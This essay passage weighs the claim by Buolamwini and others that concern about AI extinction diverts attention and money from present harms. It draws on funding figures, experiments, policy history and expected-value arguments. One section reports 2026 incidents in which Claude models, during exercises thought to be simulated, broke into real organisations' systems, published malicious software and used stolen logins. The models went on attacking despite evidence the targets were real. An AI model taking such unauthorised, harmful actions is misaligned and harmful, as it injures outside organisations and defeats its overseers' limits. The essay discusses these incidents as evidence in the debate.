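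Bender and Hanna questioned the evidence of progress. The best score on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, had risen from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Hanna objected that success on such a test need not carry over to real work, and Bender objected that the answers might have been in the training data. These are sensible objections to a benchmark. But Hanna also dismissed Krueger's statement that leading companies use AI to write almost all their code, and AI does now write most of it. Bender's "never" may still be right, but flaws in benchmarks are not enough to support it.

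Hanna made the diversion claim most directly near the end, saying that policy on extinction was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. She said it had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labour protections and transparency about data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but in the same month he signed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, so policy on data transparency had not been entirely foreclosed. Bender said that one of the nine AI forums Senator Chuck Schumer held for the US Senate was entirely about existential risk. She was replying to Sanders, who had complained that the Senate was not discussing the threat. But one forum in nine also seems a modest share if the subject was crowding out others.

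### Why rogue AI might be very unlikely

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives a fuller argument about probability than Buolamwini or Gebru does. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote the essay for the magazine Noema in response to the extinction statement. Three of the four work at Mila, the Montreal institute founded by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement.

They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and ask how it would kill everyone. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity and chips. It would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and factories to do without them, and the four expect these to take a long time to develop. It cannot hunt people unless governments give it weapons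 of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. At each of these "checkpoints", humans could see the danger growing and intervene.

The argument depends on mines and factories, so it has aged better than claims about what models can't do. Its weak point is the assumption that people would both notice and act. The four consider that an AI system could manipulate people into building what it needs, and they recommend public education and software of the kind used against phishing. Those measures seem inadequate against a system much cleverer than a human scammer.

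They compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs everything else however improbable it is. The comparison works against anyone who relies on tiny probabilities and vast future populations, but not against someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1%. That person doesn't need an infinite penalty, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, so the disagreement is then about whether the 1% estimate is right.

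Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws and that a rule designed for one danger can worsen another. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it would also make models harder to inspect and help a few companies keep a monopoly. They claim that prioritising existential risk may harm work on known risks, while "the converse is not true". But if attention is finite, focusing on known risks can also draw it away from existential risk. The asymmetry holds only if fixing present problems also does much to prevent extinction.

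The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and four co-authors brought the claim into academic ethics with *AI and the falling sky* (2024), in the Journal of Medical Ethics. They retell a Buddhist story in which a fruit falls on a hare, who decides that the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They warn that considering existential risk in isolation pushes other ethical questions aside. The story makes the warning memorable, but using it presupposes that the alarm about AI is false, which is the point in dispute.

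### Executives who said the same

Some of the people who called extinction talk a distraction had a commercial interest in AI. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, said shortly before the Bletchley summit that doomsday scenarios could divert politicians from immediate dangers such as mass-produced misinformation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that speculation about the future should not crowd out nearer problems. Meta was releasing models for others to download and modify, and strict controls on powerful AI would have threatened that strategy. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google.

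Gomez's and Clegg's interests do not make the claim false, any more than Sam Altman's interests make extinction impossible. But they complicate Gebru's account of motives, because if fear of extinction were simply good for business, Gomez and Clegg would have had little reason to play it down. A narrower version of her account is still plausible, in which costly rules suit the largest laboratories and hurt their smaller or more open rivals. Gebru and Clegg also agree less than they seem to. Gebru wants courts and regulators to hold companies like Meta to account, while a politician could call extinction a distraction and then do nothing about present harms either.

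### How Buolamwini compares

Buolamwini is more guarded than Bender or Gebru about whether superintelligence is plausible. She rejects superintelligent agents as an existential risk, which is close to the Noema article's conclusion, but she has not given comparable reasons or said whether she thinks superintelligence is impossible or merely remote.

Buolamwini has said less than Gebru about companies promoting fear for gain. In chapter 12 of *Unmasking AI* she challenges companies to show that they mean their warnings, but also wonders whether powerful people really are afraid, if only for their own position. Gebru believes something similar about billionaires, alongside her theory about marketing. Richards and colleagues think most people raising the alarm are sincere. In chapter 12 Buolamwini does not accuse companies of using the fear to win lenient regulation, or say how much of the fear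 she thinks is sales talk.

Buolamwini and Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, differ most in whom they engage with. Buolamwini has briefed a president, shared a stage with Altman and spoken to investors, while Gebru wants research to stop depending on corporate money. The contrast has limits, because Gebru signed a 2023 statement on AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, and her demand for liability depends on governments enforcing the law. Buolamwini also trusts legislation more than company promises.

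Buolamwini does not oppose efforts to prevent fatal AI systems. Gomez said that existential threats should be studied, and Richards and colleagues support some of that research, especially on detecting manipulation by AI. Gebru and Torres would rather nobody tried to build AGI. Buolamwini has not said whether she would fund research into controlling systems more capable than people, or how much she would spend on it if the money did not come from work on present harms.

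## Replies from researchers who take extinction risk seriously, and the evidence

Most researchers who worry about extinction have answered the general charge that this worry distracts from present harms, but few have answered Buolamwini by name. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, quotes her sentence about resources and legislative attention, then looks for evidence of the shift she describes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, object that *Unmasking AI* moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. They find similar looseness in the work of Yoshua Bengio, who is on the other side of the dispute.

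### Whether attention is a fixed quantity

Brauner and Chan, who had helped draft the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, made an early reply to the wider charge in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023). They argued that present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to build AI that reliably does what its makers intend. For example, a health system used software to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but the software measured need by past spending. Because less money had gone to Black patients, it underestimated how ill they were. Another cause is competition combined with weak accountability, which pushes organisations to deploy systems before checking them. If the causes are the same, work on either problem can help with both.

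The hospital example only partly supports this. People chose a bad measure, and an auditor could find this by comparing patients' scores with their health. Researchers who fear loss of control worry about a system that behaves well whenever an auditor is looking. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ, and a funder with one grant still has to choose between them.

In December 2023, seven months after the extinction statement, Grunewald, who works in AI governance, looked for signs that concern about extinction was diverting attention from present harms. He examined new policies, Google searches, critics' Twitter followings, grants and the history of environmentalism. Searches for Buolamwini, the Algorithmic Justice League and "algorithmic bias" were all higher after extinction had been in the news than before. He also estimated how interest in extinction affected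 interest in other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. The estimated effect on searches for Buolamwini was indistinguishable from zero.

These estimates hold only if nothing else affected both sets of searches, and something probably did. A news story that quoted both Hinton and Buolamwini, for example, could have led readers to look up each of them. Grunewald admits this, and discloses that he is closer to the camp worried about extinction. He also reports that three of the four round tables on risk at Bletchley Park dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness, which counts against his conclusion.

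An experiment can control for other news by randomly assigning what people read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, for three studies between February and June 2024. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI might do.

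Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's studies were more worried about present harms than existential ones, even after reading about extinction. The extinction headlines raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower their concern about present harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. There was no drop in the third and largest study.

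Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes extinction risk seriously, concluded in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiment is too limited to establish that, because participants saw only five headlines, far less than years of coverage, and did not have to divide a budget.

### Budgets and laws

Buolamwini's claim is about how institutions divide limited time and money. A legislative committee that spends the morning on one subject cannot spend it on another, and a foundation cannot give the same money to two applicants. A member of the public who rates dangers faces no such limit and can rate every one nine out of ten.

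Grunewald's figures on grants include Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League. The Ford Foundation awarded it $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, so the later grant was worth almost four times as much per year. Gebru's institute also received a new Ford grant that month. Ford may have begun considering both 2023 grants before the extinction statement, so they are weak evidence of the statement's longer-term effects, but they make a sudden loss of support in 2023 implausible.

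Later figures show a wide funding gap between the two fields. The main funders of AI safety gave more than $500 million in 2025 and planned to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a compilation of best guesses. These totals count some money twice, and not all of it is for work on extinction. In October 2025 ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, to the Humanity AI initiative, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025). The initiative's subjects include labour, democracy and education. Gebru's institute was among the first recipients, with $500,000, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

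The gap is large, but it does not show that money moved from one field to the other, because the two fields have mostly different donors. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and supports about a dozen causes. If it had spent less on AI safety, the money would more likely have gone to its other causes, such as global health, than to audits of face recognition. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have long funded work like Buolamwini's and still do.

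President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, at the height of the alarm about advanced AI. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publications site, he wanted to hold developers to "standards that protect against unlawful discrimination and abuse", including in the justice system. The order also required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Concern about advanced AI did not stop the order from addressing discrimination, and may even have helped to get it signed.

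President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Three days later he signed another, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). His stated reasons were that existing policies held back innovation and that AI must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not mention extinction. The repeal ended the reporting rules for powerful models and the civil rights provisions, so people on both sides of the 2023 dispute lost something.

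Events in Britain fit Buolamwini's claim better. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which dated from the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. The renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on "the most serious risks", according to the UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" and said the government had previously committed to tackling such harms through the safety institute, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

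Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in his statement *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the institute's staff had always concentrated on security, and that his department dealt with bias through a separate programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The government opened that programme in 2023 with up to £400,000, compared with the £100 million it gave the taskforce that became the institute.

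Ministers therefore did rank bias below other harms, but those were mostly crime and threats to national security. Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, several of which already hurt people. Kyle (2025) turned to risks that might come "from the models themselves" only at the end of a letter to a parliamentary committee. The announcement came three weeks after Trump's attack on "ideological bias", which may have influenced it, though Kyle did not say so.

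### Whether being real makes a harm the greater danger

In May 2023, just after Geoffrey Hinton left Google, CNN asked him about Gebru and other critics who had left the company before him. He said their concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Buolamwini objects to this kind of ranking, and Hinton based his on the size of the possible harm.

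Researchers who give extinction risk high priority usually defend that ranking by multiplying how bad an outcome would be by how likely it is. The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big bang, low bar* in reply to a Nature editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The title refers to the principle that the bigger a catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

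An example with invented numbers, purely for illustration, shows how this works. Suppose existing AI will contribute to 10,000 deaths a year for twenty years, or 200,000 in all. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would have the same expected toll if its chance over those years were 1 in 40,000:

200,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000025

For anyone who puts the chance of the catastrophe above the break-even figure, its expected death toll is higher than the number of certain deaths. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction at 5%, two thousand times the break-even figure.

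However, even if extinction is the greater danger, trying to prevent it could be a worse use of a funder's next $10 million. Suppose that spending the money on audits would prevent 10,000 of the 200,000 deaths. To do as well, spending it on extinction risk would have to lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 800,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, or rule out that a project has made matters worse by helping companies build more capable systems.

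Estimates of the danger itself are guesses too. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) examines the usual argument as three steps: an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster), then superintelligence, then lethal misalignment. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets a total of 12.5%, while someone who gives each step 5% gets 1 in 8,000. An audit can't settle which estimate is right. Yet even the lower figure is above the break-even point in the example, which helps explain why doubts about the numbers rarely change the minds of people who accept the method. Buolamwini does not accept the method because she thinks such rankings leave out injustice.

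Buolamwini's word "sentient" does not fit the argument about loss of control, which Swoboda and colleagues set out without mentioning consciousness. Software can pursue a goal without having feelings, as a chess program does when it defends its king. She could drop the word and still consider superintelligent agents far-fetched.

### Break-ins during tests, and harms outside them

When Buolamwini called the threat hypothetical in 2023, there were few real cases to cite against that view. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that their instructions described as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside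 systems installed, and then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger evidence that the surroundings were real. The model became more willing to acknowledge possible harm but generally attacked anyway, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's checks before release had not shown that the model would behave this badly.

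In a separate test, UK government testers deliberately allowed internet access. The same model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These cases are evidence that training can produce behaviour developers did not want, and that developers can fail to find it in time. Both claims are steps in the argument about loss of control, but the cases offer much less support for the further step to extinction. In the four incidents it reported in September, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The company was investigating its own product, though it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. People had told the models to attack something and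 had left the connection open, which is consistent with Alex Hanna's argument that talk of rogue agents hides human decisions. But the decisions of the people who set up the test do not explain why the model carried on when the clues became stronger.

Over the same period, AI already in use was linked to far worse harm. People were still being wrongfully arrested after false face matches. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly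 ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

If over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, then the strike is the kind of killing Buolamwini warned about when she spoke of armies using AI to choose targets. If outdated intelligence was the only cause, commanders without AI might have made the same mistake, though perhaps more slowly.

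### Whether sincere companies would withhold their tools

Buolamwini challenged companies that say they fear extinction to stop releasing the tools they say could cause it. They have sometimes delayed or restricted releases. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and released it that November. In November 2026 Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in those fields could apply for the same underlying model under the name Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

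Restrictions like these lose a company customers, so they are some evidence that it takes misuse seriously. They fall short of what Buolamwini asked for, and even her test may be too easy. Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during exercises the company runs before release, so a company that feared losing control would have to consider not building such models at all. Anthropic released new ones two months after reporting the break-ins.

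Anthropic says it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development". Its position is consistent if stopping alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. But any company in a race can say this, even one that hopes there will never be an agreement, and outsiders have little way of telling which companies are sincere. Buolamwini's challenge also does not apply to most signatories of the extinction statement. As Brauner and Chan point out, they were academics, who had no product to withhold.

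### Attempts to join the two concerns

Brauner and Chan proposed four measures that they thought would help with both present harms and extinction risk. They wanted public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI laboratories, and human control of critical decisions, with no lethal autonomous weapons. The fourth measure was more funding for research on safety and AI's social effects, much of it public money for researchers outside industry. Buolamwini has campaigned for outside testing and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Brauner and Chan cite bias in facial recognition as a harm that audits revealed.

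Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety still tend to study different things. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the language of the two fields' papers. Ethics papers concentrate on bias, fairness and the effects of systems in use, while only safety papers use terms for catastrophic risks or for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes shared research programmes and venues. Shared venues would make it easier to borrow methods, but the fields would still compete for some of the same grants.

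Others have tried to link present harms to existential risk. Shiri Dori-Hacohen's objection to the pause letter drew on *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which she wrote with Benjamin Bucknall before ChatGPT came out. They argued that existing AI can raise the risk of other catastrophes by changing who holds power and by degrading the information people rely on. In a severe pandemic, for example, a government needs people to believe accurate warnings, and software that spreads falsehoods makes that harder. On this account, work against misinformation today may also reduce existential risk.

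The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption wear down a society's ability to recover. Eventually a shock that the society could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Accumulative risk is closer to Buolamwini's warning that AI can kill people slowly, but it is hard to test because nobody knows how much of this damage a society can absorb. Kasirzadeh also treats present harms as adding to existential risk because together they might bring down a civilisation, while for Buolamwini a patient who dies waiting for a kidney has suffered a grave harm even if civilisation carries on.
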